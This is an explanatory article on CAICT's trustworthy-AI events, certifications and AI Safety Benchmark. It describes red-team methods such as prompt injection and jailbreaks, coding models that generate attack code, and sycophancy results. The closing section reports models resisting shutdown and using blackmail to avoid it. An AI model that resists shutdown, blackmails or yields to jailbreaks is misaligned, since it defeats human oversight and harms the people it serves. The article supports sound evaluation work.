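# The CAICT Trustworthy AI Summit and its AI safety evaluations

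## What is the Trustworthy AI Summit, and who runs it?

The Trustworthy AI Summit (可信AI峰会) is a recurring event of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research and testing institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). CAICT uses such events to publish white papers, standards and the results of its AI model tests, often with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body whose secretariat is at CAICT. The summit's dates, cities, organisers and releases remain unconfirmed for every year from 2020 to 2026. Several of CAICT's main documents on trustworthy AI came out elsewhere, mostly in Shanghai during the much larger annual World AI Conference.

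### The institute, its ministry and its alliance

CAICT began in telecommunications and has since expanded into cloud computing, big data, the industrial internet and AI. In its 2021 service guide, *产品服务导册*, CAICT describes itself as a public research institution directly under MIIT. By its own count in the guide, it had taken the lead in supporting the drafting of 17 national-level and 112 ministerial policy documents since 2013. It also works on the standards that follow from policy, and offers testing, certification and consulting to government bodies and companies.

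MacroPolo (2021), a US think tank on China's economy, called CAICT an influential government think tank that often represents the position of the ministry above it, but CAICT's white papers are only recommendations and bind nobody. Even so, foreign researchers who want to discuss AI testing with someone in China tend to approach CAICT. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used open sources to look for government-linked Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the US and UK AI safety institutes. It listed five as most promising and recommended CAICT for evaluations. China has since set up an official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that includes CAICT.

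IAPS judged that CAICT probably has a high degree of influence over Chinese AI companies through its leading role in the AIIA alliance. The two organisations share leadership and staff. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. Wang Yuntao, a CAICT researcher, listed both organisations under his name on the title slide of a talk on Chinese AI policy (Wang, in *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*). AIIA also has its own committees, including one on safety governance, which organises events jointly with CAICT's AI research institute.

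As AIIA's secretariat, CAICT follows up on what member companies and other signatories agree to. After AIIA published its voluntary AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, CAICT promised to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. If AIIA's name appears beside CAICT's on a document, it shows that CAICT has involved its industry network, but it is weak evidence that a separate organisation has checked the work.

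### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from attack), so translators have to choose how to render it. The newsletter ChinAI uses both words, separated by a slash, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The official English title of a set of company pledges that CAICT helped launch in July 2025 uses "Security and Safety" for the single word *anquan*.

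Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a CAICT event or test can cover both. One example is the AI safety governance forum that CAICT and AIIA scheduled for October 2026. In an advance notice, *AIIC2026丨安全治理论坛开启报名，共探AI治理新路径*, the journalist Guan (管, 2026) gave two reasons for holding it. The first is that large models are becoming useful to network defenders, who use them to hunt for threats, reduce false alarms, find software flaws and trace attacks. The second is that models and agents create risks, including prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), escape from the sandbox meant to contain a program, and leaked credentials. An English-speaking organiser might well have put the first topic in a cybersecurity conference and the second in an AI safety workshop.

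IAPS found that CAICT's "safety" evaluations also cover gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". A model's good result on a Chinese safety test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the test measured.

### What CAICT means by "trustworthy"

CAICT set out its idea of trustworthy AI in July 2021, before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public. The founding document was the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which CAICT wrote with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of JD, one of China's largest e-commerce companies. MacroPolo called it China's first high-profile white paper on the subject. The preface opens with Xi Jinping's 2018 call for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable, and the AI principles that the G20 countries adopted in 2019. It then describes industry's actual problem as turning agreed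 principles into engineering practice.

They name stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns, and then set out the qualities an AI system should have. In a 2023 slide deck, Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, arranged these under five headings and attached measures to each:

| Property | Examples of what a developer should do |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Let a human take over; protect the model against attack; monitor it in operation |
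| Transparent and explainable | Explain the algorithm, its functions and the system's intent |
| Data protection | Assess data risks; apply differential privacy; monitor data security |
| Clear responsibility | Keep better system logs; set up a way to compensate users |
| Diversity and inclusion | Design for fairness; collect comprehensive data samples |

Wang spread the measures over three stages of a product's life: planning and design, research and testing, and operation. To these he added company culture and management, and industry standards with tests for security, robustness, reproducibility, traceability and fairness. He said that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI is not enough. He noted that programmers find ethical problems hard to solve and that some scholars suspect companies of publishing principles as moral whitewash.

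He gave examples of how a broad property becomes a requirement. For synthetic video, he wanted developers to add a visible label so that viewers know what they are watching, and a hidden watermark so that regulators can trace the source. He also wanted platforms to filter harmful and private material out of the training data before launch and to keep monitoring content after it. For recommendation systems, which can trap people in an "information cocoon" of similar items, he wanted an easy way for users to report what they dislike. Because few users do so, he said the system should also treat recent clicks as a sign of interest and items that a user saw but skipped as a sign of disinterest.

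On technology, the 2021 authors recommended two methods in particular. The first is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates to it while each keeps its raw data at home. The second is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to a computation so that its output reveals very little about any one person. In the standard definition, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible outputs,

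P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and an observer can hardly tell from the output whether a given person's record was in the data.

*Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the document, describes both methods as ways to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. That is fair for attackers who want data, but the methods alone do much less against an attacker who feeds the system a doctored input. Wang's slides include an example of such an attack, in which the company RealAI reportedly unlocked 19 mobile phones with specially made glasses that fooled their face recognition. Robustness testing, also part of his scheme, addresses such attacks more directly.

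The white paper's policy recommendations are more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance against AI failures, and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The caution about AGI was unusual in an industry document in 2021, but it was advice, not Chinese policy. By April 2023, according to BestHub, a site that condenses and reposts technical articles, the Communist Party's Central Committee was stressing the importance of developing general AI while managing its risks.

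CAICT's list of concerns grew as the technology changed. *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), a study of large models that CAICT produced with the AI company SenseTime, covers security holes, privacy leaks, bias, copyright infringement and misuse. According to IAPS, a CAICT paper on the governance of large models extends to AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control of AI systems. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed to the SenseTime study, so companies that build the models have from the start helped define what makes one trustworthy. They know the systems best, and they also have an interest in standards they can meet.

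### Where CAICT's documents came out

Chinese organisers distinguish a summit (峰会), a forum (论坛) and a conference (大会), and translators render 可信 as either "trustworthy" or "trusted", so an English report of a "trusted AI conference" could refer to any of several events.

CAICT released the 2021 white paper during that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, the China Daily reporter He Wei wrote in *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021). CSET dates the paper's publication to 9 July 2021. The 2022 conference included a Trustworthy AI Forum, which OPPO Amber Lab, the phone maker's security laboratory, described in *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*. In 2023, CAICT launched a white paper with Tsinghua University and Ant Group at the conference's forum on large models and AI-generated content.

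The occasions below are those that have a date and an actual or planned release. None of them is an edition of the Trustworthy AI Summit.

| Date | City | Occasion | Organisers named | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2021 | Shanghai | World AI Conference | None named | *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* | CSET; He |
| 1 September 2022 | Shanghai | Trustworthy AI Forum, World AI Conference | CAICT and JD's research institute | *2022 Trustworthy AI Industry Ecosystem Development Report* | OPPO Amber Lab |
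| 7 July 2023 | Shanghai | Forum on large models, World AI Conference | None named | *Trusted AI Technology and Application Progress White Paper (2023)* | BestHub |
| 26 July 2025 | Shanghai | Plenary on AI development and safety, World AI Conference | CnAISDA | *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* | Secrss |
| 16 October 2026 (scheduled) | Jinan | AI safety governance forum, AI Industry Conference | CAICT's AI research institute and AIIA's safety governance committee | Several governance documents, titles not announced | Guan |

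The Jinan forum was part of a wider three-day conference. CAICT organised the conference with Shandong province's industry department and the Jinan city government, and its theme was the use of AI in industry, according to the local broadcaster 济南广播电视台's *欢迎报名丨2026人工智能产业大会报名通道正式开启，共绘AI赋能新图景* (2026). "Safe and controllable" was the last of five strands on the programme, after innovation, applications, cooperation across the industry and openness.

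Other CAICT publications have no launch event, including the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (April 2022), which has a part on trustworthiness and safety, and the December 2023 study with SenseTime. CAICT also releases figures at events that have little to do with trustworthy AI specifically. At an industry forum in Beijing in late 2025, it put the size of China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $170 billion (World Internet Conference (2025)). Coverage of another forum included an estimate of unresolved safety problems in the world's mainstream language models (World Internet Conference (2026)). CAICT's cloud computing conferences are a separate series.

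### The 2022 forum in Shanghai

The 2022 forum is the best publicly documented of the events with "trustworthy AI" in their names. It was held on 1 September, the first day of that year's World AI Conference, at an art museum on Shanghai's West Bund. CAICT and JD's research institute co-hosted it under the guidance of the conference's organising committee. Its supporters included Ant Group, OPPO, IJCAI (which runs one of the main international AI research conferences), the Shanghai AI industry association and a committee of the China Communications Standards Association.

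More than 20 experts, officials and company representatives took part. Shang Yuying, deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government, opened the event by saying that data privacy, biased algorithms and security risks had become worldwide concerns. Four announcements followed, and the day closed with keynote speeches and a round-table discussion.

CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, launched an evaluation system for trustworthy AI that covers what a product can do, how mature its applications are and how well its maker controls risk. CAICT's East China branch and JD opened a joint laboratory, and Tao Dacheng of JD attended the ceremony. The two hosts also worked with other research institutes and companies on a report on the trustworthy AI industry, which they released with a map of the field and recommendations. Ant Group, Tsinghua University and CAICT's cloud computing and big data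 institute launched Ant-Jian, a platform where companies can test their AI systems for security weaknesses.

Wang's slides credit Tao with "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness, from a talk at a World AI Conference forum on trusted AI. The rulers are stability (the system resists malicious attack), interpretability (people can understand its decisions), privacy protection (it does not leak information about individuals or groups) and fairness (it treats all users fairly). They leave out responsibility, one of CAICT's five headings, probably because running tests on a model can't measure it. Responsibility depends on logs, contracts and someone who will pay compensation when things go wrong.

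OPPO Amber Lab has an interest in the event because OPPO supported it. Its account covers who launched what better than whether any of it worked, and it gives no test scores or pass marks for the new evaluation system. It does show that JD and Ant, which build and sell AI systems, worked with CAICT on the laboratory, the report and the testing platform, while CAICT presented the evaluation system under its own name.

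## How does a company get its model assessed and certified?

A company has to apply to enter its product for the test it wants in CAICT's Trusted AI assessment (可信AI评估), a programme of many narrow tests, each with its own standard. The programme is separate from the compulsory filing of public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. CAICT and its laboratories also run assessments under other names, such as Trusted Cloud, which follow much the same steps and provide some of the best-documented examples.

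### From standard to certificate

CAICT bases its assessments on standards, which list what a product must do and often how to test it. Some are industry standards approved by MIIT. CAICT led the drafting of a series for large-model platforms, which the ministry approved in August 2026, according to *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai. The series covers data processing, training, inference (running a trained model) and the management of computing resources, and four of the standards were due to take effect on 1 November 2026. They are meant to help buyers choose a platform and assessors test one.

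Other standards have less backing. CTTL, a CAICT testing laboratory, wrote its own method for testing large models on car-sales and service platforms, then certified the first product against it, the car website Autohome's Cangjie model. The method covers general abilities, knowledge of the car trade, multimodal abilities, and security and compliance, according to CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform*. In the same announcement, CTTL invited more car-service companies to help develop future standards.

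Once it has a standard, CAICT opens a "batch" and invites companies to apply. In a 2026 call for AI marketing and customer-service platforms, CAICT used a standard from a joint working group of the China Communications Standards Association and the China Advertising Association. CTTL planned to test only the parts most directly related to a platform's capabilities, including its architecture, recommendations, call-centre functions and data security. Companies that had already built such a platform could apply by scanning a QR code and filling in a form by 30 June.

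Who pays for the testing is unconfirmed. CAICT listed a deadline and a contact person in that call but no fee, so testing may be free, or CAICT may discuss the price with each applicant. This matters because a tester that depends on entrants' fees has a reason to please them.

After testing, the result can be a simple pass, a level on a scale or a numerical baseline. Huawei Cloud's certificate of June 2026 is the most precise example. Huawei entered a service that runs AI models for other companies and delivers their output as tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. To reach the baseline for general business use, the service had to:

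- produce at least 55 tokens a second
- begin its answer within 0.9 seconds
- complete 99.9% of calls successfully.

Those figures come from 中华网's *华为云MaaS获信通院高质量Token服务首批认证* (2026), a promotional article on a Chinese web portal. The full assessment had 24 indicators in six modules. *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026), a brief in the Securities Times (证券时报), lists the modules as model services, performance, trustworthiness, operations, user experience, and metering and billing. All three published thresholds concern speed and reliability, and neither article gives one for trustworthiness, although the certificate includes the words "Trusted AI".

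CAICT issued Huawei's certificate at a seminar it hosted in Beijing on 16 June. It often hands out certificates at events like this, and the companies then publicise them. Their announcements tend to stress being first. Huawei Cloud was in the first batch for token services, and SenseTime was the first to get the top grade for multimodal models. CAICT opens new assessments so often that many companies can claim a first.

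### SenseTime's Level 4+ grade

In January 2025, CAICT launched an assessment of multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. Its AI research institute led the work, using the *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models*, a standard drafted by more than 60 organisations. The assessment had four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing) and more than 30 indicators.

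SenseTime submitted its SenseNova Unified Large Model for assessment and reports in *A First in China* that CAICT gave it Level 4+, the highest grade available. The company says the model did outstandingly well at combining different kinds of input, converting one kind into another, and understanding and generating material across them. It also reports strong results for practical use, including the range of industries covered and ease of use.

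The announcement has no scores for the individual indicators, no description of the lower levels and no count of other entrants, so readers can't tell whether SenseTime narrowly beat its rivals or was the only company to try for the top grade. The results SenseTime chose to report are all about capability, and a model could do very well on every one of them and still give dangerous advice.

A customer could also reasonably conclude from the announcement that CAICT had graded SenseNova V6. The announcement credits the grade to the Unified model, which SenseTime launched in January 2025, but it illustrates SenseNova's strengths with V6, which followed in April and could analyse videos up to ten minutes long.

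### The seventh batch of 2024

CAICT runs these assessments often. It had reached its seventh batch by 5 August 2024, which is about one batch a month if the numbering restarted in January. The count comes from *CAICT's 7th Batch of AI Model Evaluations* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter.

The products and standards in the seventh batch are unconfirmed, but Ding mentions assessments that include a score for precision and recall. These are two standard measures for a system that has to find something, such as harmful messages in a stream of ordinary ones:

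precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all the items it should have flagged

If 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a filter flags 80, of which 60 are harmful, its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. A tester needs both numbers, because a filter that flags every message has perfect recall but only 10% precision. A single grade on a certificate would not show whether a product tends to flag harmless messages, which annoys users, or to let harmful ones through.

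### The 2026 safety and security batch

In early 2026, CAICT announced its first batch of safety and security assessments for the year. It invited Chinese companies to register their models, with testing to follow in June and July, and said that it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories and picks out a test from each:

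| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| The model itself | Safety and security of large language models that write code |
| Platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models |
| Applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | Automated safety and security tests involving AI agents |
| Infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

The evaluations cover much more than chatbot answers, so phone makers and companies that sell development tools could also enter. The fourth category tests AI tools used for protection, so a good result means that a tool is useful to defenders, not necessarily that the tool itself is safe. The last test's English name is ambiguous. "Autonomy" could mean how much code an AI writes without human help or how little the code depends on outside suppliers, though the second meaning would fit better under infrastructure.

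It is unconfirmed whether CAICT has published the results of this batch. The nearest candidate is the first set of results from its assessment of AI agents that look for flaws in software, released in late October 2026. The security company 360 was the first in China to pass, with a system called Tulongfeng (图龙锋), according to *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) in the telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报. CAICT judged the system on 12 requirements under four headings: the variety of targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of its findings.

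That assessment would fit the category of AI used for security, but its name places it under the governance of internet agents, and nothing connects it to the June and July tests. It also rewards agents for finding flaws accurately and with little human help. This ability is valuable to defenders, but attackers want it too, so a safety evaluator elsewhere might record the same result as a warning.

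### What a certificate shows

A certificate shows that one version of a product met one standard, which the company chose, at the time of the test. Some certificates name the version. In July 2026, CAICT and CTTL certified version V28 of a platform that helps developers put voice control onto chips, made by the speech-technology company AISpeech. The company received the certificate at CAICT's Trusted Cloud conference in Beijing, according to 中华网's *再获权威认证！思必驰成为首批通过云模芯用协同功能检验的企业* (2026). The certificate covers how well the platform links cloud services, models, chips and applications. AISpeech took it as proof that it could supply "safe and trustworthy" AI to every industry, but a test of whether the parts work together is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

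It is harder to know what the certificate still covers when the product is an online service. Huawei's platform hosts models from several developers, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, and Huawei advertises how quickly it can add new ones. Customers in December may therefore be using models that were not on the platform when CAICT tested it in June. The speed figures might well still be accurate, since they depend partly on Huawei's hardware and software, but a finding about the models' output would become outdated much sooner.

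A certificate is still useful to a buyer. It saves each customer from running the same tests, and customers can check a threshold such as 0.9 seconds and write it into a contract. Certificates are much less useful for judging the safety of Chinese models in general, because of how products come to be tested.

### Choosing the test and helping to write it

Companies choose whether to enter, so the list of certificates over-represents products that were likely to pass. A company can first test its product privately against the published requirements and decide not to enter if it fails. In a hypothetical market of 100 models, 40 would pass a test. If 30 of those 40 enter, along with 5 of the other 60, the pass rate among entrants is 86% (30 of 35), compared with 40% for the whole market. If the tester publicises only the passes, outsiders see the 30 successes but not the 5 failures.

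Chinese developers disclose little about safety when they don't have to. SemiAnalysis, a US technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had such results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have run tests privately. Readers can therefore infer very little from a handful of good certificates about the hundreds of models with no public result.

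Companies that help write a standard have an interest in being able to meet it. It is unclear from SenseTime's announcement whether the company was among the 60 or more organisations behind the multimodal standard. The overlap is clearer in two later cases. In June 2026, AISpeech joined a CAICT-led group building shared industry benchmarks, and it received its certificate in July. Huawei Cloud received its certificate at the same seminar where it and CAICT began preparing an AIIA working group on token services. The group came too late to make the test Huawei had passed any easier, but it could influence the next one.

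None of this proves that the standards are lax, and CAICT has good reasons to work with companies. It could buy an AI smartphone in a shop, but it can't inspect a company's internal development platform without the company's permission. Companies also have useful expertise, such as knowing what response times are realistic, and they are more likely to adopt a standard that they helped to write. CAICT isn't alone in working with companies. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that a different MIIT institute was recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark.

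Industry participation also seems to have kept CAICT's safety testing going. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks had been maintained. He later called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", and gave its work with AIIA to bring in companies as one reason. The public would have learned less from a stricter benchmark that nobody entered or updated.

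The selection effect is easiest to avoid with open models, because testers can download them without waiting for a company to apply. CAICT has published full results, including poor grades, for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Such full disclosure is unusual. ChinAI found that CAICT had anonymised most of the test results in its November 2025 safety report, so the public usually learns which companies passed but seldom which failed.

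## What do the safety tests measure, and what have they found?

CAICT's main safety test for large models is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it has run with AIIA since 2024. CAICT reports failure rates and risk grades for groups of models, and the results are often poor. In July 2025, for example, it rated 11 of 15 coding models as medium or high risk. But it rarely says which models did badly, and it has published little testing of the most severe risks, such as people losing control of an AI system.

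### What the benchmark covers

CAICT launched the benchmark with more than 30 other organisations, according to its January 2026 report on AI safety governance. The benchmark has more than a million test items covering legal red lines, data security and social ethics. CAICT divides these three areas into more than 30 types of risk.

CAICT also uses more than 20 attack methods, because a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. In a typical test of this kind, the tester takes a harmful request, disguises it (for instance, as an instruction inside a document that the model has to summarise), sends it to the model and judges the response. The main result is usually a rate:

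harmful output rate = harmful responses / prompts sent

CAICT's method for judging the responses is unconfirmed. Human reviewers and automated graders can disagree about borderline answers, so two testers could get quite different rates from the same model.

In 2025, CAICT reorganised the benchmark under a second version of its framework, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The original three areas mostly cover what a model writes. Judging by their names, the new dimensions also cover how well defences work, how products behave in particular settings, and risks from the most capable models.

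*Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a related test, illustrates how much "safety" can depend on Chinese law. It contains 2,000 short factual questions about law, policy and ethics. The researchers, who work at CAICT and at Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall shopping group, argue that a model needs this knowledge before a company can safely deploy it in a given region. They also analysed how this knowledge relates to robustness, because a model could know a rule and still break it under attack.

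### The rounds from April 2024 to May 2025

AI Safety in China reported that AIIA was planning the benchmark by February 2024, when one of its working groups scheduled a meeting about it. The test was then called SafetyAI Bench. CAICT announced the first results on WeChat on 10 April. A few days later, Ding (2024) wrote in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* that CAICT wanted the benchmark to become authoritative. The models and scores in the first round are unconfirmed.

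The first round included the topics "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI. CAICT was therefore testing for something close to loss of control from the start. If the items were questions for a chatbot, though, they would be weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can give reassuring answers about power and still act differently once it has tools and a goal.

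At the World AI Conference, Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI research institute, presented the priorities for the second quarter of 2024, which were social ethics and red lines in developing and using AI. He spoke at a forum run by Concordia AI, the safety organisation behind the newsletter AI Safety in China, according to the newsletter's *Concordia AI holds the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum*.

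In the fourth quarter, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, including DeepSeek-VL-Chat. It used prompt injection and other attacks, and did not attribute the scores to companies. It is unconfirmed where CAICT released the results, or whether any round of testing was linked to the Trustworthy AI Summit.

The update of 8 May 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning output that is false or doesn't match what the user supplied. In its January 2026 report, CAICT describes how to check for both. To find false statements, a tester compares the output with authoritative sources or a bank of standard answers. To find mismatches, the tester looks for contradictions with the user's input or the earlier conversation, and checks whether the model understood the request. In a contract summary, for example, misstating the law would fail the first check, and inventing a clause would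 fail the second.

CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal models. It does not date these figures, but they probably come from the May round. In the hallucination results that ChinAI saw in CAICT's report, all fifteen models were above 10%, and their rates varied widely. The rate in everyday use could be much lower or higher, depending on how hard CAICT's questions were.

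### Fifteen coding models

The July 2025 round is the most informative so far. CAICT tested 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.AI's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results in a safety report on 24 November.

CAICT built the test set by taking code from real open-source projects, making risky samples from it, and using prompt attacks to generate malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 programming scenarios and 13 attack methods. That makes 9 × 14 × 13 = 1,638 combinations, so an even spread would give about nine items for each. The full set is large enough to estimate an overall rate, but nine items are very few for judging how a model handles a particular attack in one language and scenario.

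CAICT rated one model as "controllable risk", its best grade, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. That makes 11 of 15, or 73%, medium or worse. AI Safety in China summarised the results for three kinds of task:

| Task | Example of the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text to code | A user describes an attack and asks for the program | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts |
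| Code to code | A user asks for a malicious rewrite of existing code | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Code to text | A model explains code wrongly | Models made errors, but with less potential for misuse |

The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with advanced prompt attacks. The newsletter also reports that 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes, but it is unclear what the 9.5% is a share of. If it is a share of all outputs, about 29% of the working attack code was ready to use (9.5 / 32.7). If it is a share of the working attack code, 3.1% of attempts produced something ready to use (0.327 × 0.095).

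Working attack code also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In late 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tested seven leading models on PACEbench, which simulates networks with several machines and real defences. None got past defences such as web application firewalls. This result is less reassuring now because models have become better at hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, rated a newer GLM model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February.

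### Figures that need a baseline

The November 2025 report also has a more dramatic figure. Under inducement attacks, which lead a model towards a harmful answer, a Chinese reasoning model released that year showed a "200% surge" in its rate of harmful output, in ChinAI's translation. A rise of 200% means that the rate tripled:

relative increase = (new rate − old rate) / old rate

A threefold increase could mean that the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 3%, so it still rarely worked, or from 30% to 90%, so it usually worked. The old rate can't have been above 33.3%, because tripling anything higher would exceed 100%, but the figure rules out little else.

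It is also unclear what CAICT compared the model with. If the baseline was the same model without the attack, the surge measures how effective the attack is. If the baseline was earlier models under the same attack, the surge would mean that a newer model was less safe than its predecessors, which would be a much more important finding.

A joint test by CAICT and Ant Group has a similar problem. It found that 6% of the reasoning processes of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 involved sensitive categories. This is a weakness in principle, because a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, and a filter that checks only the final answer would miss sensitive content in them. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of questions the model was asked, because 6% on ordinary questions would be far more worrying than 6% on questions designed to provoke it.

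CAICT's newest results, released on 5 November 2026, give more of the distribution. They cover sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of facts, independent judgement or principles. Across 26 models, the average rate was 9.4% and the highest was 25.5%, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Fourteen models were above 10%, eleven were below 5%, and only one was in between. Because the average falls in that gap, it describes almost none of the models. A buyer would want to know which group a model belongs to, but TMTPost's brief doesn't include model names.

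### Why the missing names matter

In its January 2026 report, CAICT anonymises scores without giving a reason. It complains that too few companies help build shared safety tests and that information about flaws stays scattered among companies. It may well think that naming the worst performers would make companies less willing to take part. CAICT runs the industry's alliance, so it might also be unable to publish embarrassing figures if it named the companies.

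Without model names, outsiders can do little with the results. They can't rerun a test on the same model or see whether its developer has fixed the problem. The average could improve from one round to the next simply because CAICT tested different models. Even for the July 2025 round, where the three companies are known, it is unconfirmed which of them made the two high-risk models. Companies seldom provide the missing information themselves. China Economic Review reported sparse safety disclosures by nine developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI.

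Like CAICT, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, withheld names when it reported scores from a Chinese-language demo of its AILuminate safety test. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says this is because the test is still under development. That reason would be less convincing for CAICT's benchmark, which has been running since 2024.

MLCommons also published more of the information needed to interpret an anonymous grade. "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference model, and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many. Of 13 models tested without external safeguards, one was Very Good, ten were Good and two were Fair. Both of the complete systems it tested, which can include filters, were Very Good. Although MLCommons kept the grades anonymous, it named three models, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, that it left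 out because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how naming the tested model can make results more informative. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, then compared it with named US and Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved developing a way to exploit a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than US ones. When CAISI tested it as an agent, none of 31 public attacks hijacked it.

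A company deciding whether to use GLM-5.2 can act on separate results for short requests and long tasks, but a single grade of "medium risk" would hide the difference between them. The US government has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, and outsiders can't repeat all of CAISI's tests because some are private. They can still run their own tests on the same model and compare the results. CAICT could have made this possible for all 15 coding models, since they were also open-source.

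### Whether the tests became narrower

In mid-2025, Ding criticised the benchmark in ChinAI for its "shrinking scope". The first round had covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while the May 2025 update covered only hallucination. He repeated the criticism when he translated part of CAICT's governance report. After reading about the coding tests in the November 2025 report, he wrote in ChinAI that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk.

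The correction seems right. CAICT has changed its subject from round to round, so one narrow round is weak evidence of a trend. CAICT also planned to cover coding from early on. According to AI Safety in China, it presented a draft standard for assessing the safety of coding models at an AIIA meeting on 2 February 2024, before the first benchmark results, and hoped to finish the standard in May. The official account of that meeting did not explicitly discuss using coding models for cyberattacks, which had become a central concern by the time CAICT published the results.

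A narrower version of Ding's criticism is still somewhat persuasive. It is unconfirmed whether CAICT has repeated the test items on power and hostility to humanity since 2024. Hallucination, malicious code and sycophancy are worth testing, but good results on them would provide little evidence about whether a capable model would resist human control.

### Loss of control and other severe risks

CAICT discusses loss of control but doesn't treat it as urgent. In the November 2025 report it ranked risks by three variables: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China gives the resulting priorities:

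| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks already present in current systems (no specific examples) | High severity and high likelihood |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
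| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats with limited reach | Little harm so far |

Whether loss of control should rank below data leaks depends mostly on how much weight severity gets. Suppose a leak has a 50% chance of happening and would do 10 units of harm, while loss of control has a 1% chance and would do 10,000. The expected harm is 5 units for the leak and 100 for loss of control. CAICT could still rank loss of control lower by arguing that its chance is far below 1%, or that little useful work is possible yet. But giving it low priority because the technology is immature has a drawback, since good tests take time to develop and people will need them before the technology matures. CAICT partly accepts this, and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

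CAICT's January 2026 report makes the risk look less remote. It cites a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown up to 84% of the time. Both results come from foreign organisations' tests of foreign models. CAICT also describes several ways to test for deception, such as giving a model misleading cues about whether it is in training or in use, but reports no results of its own from them. Results under the "frontier" dimension of its new framework are also unconfirmed.

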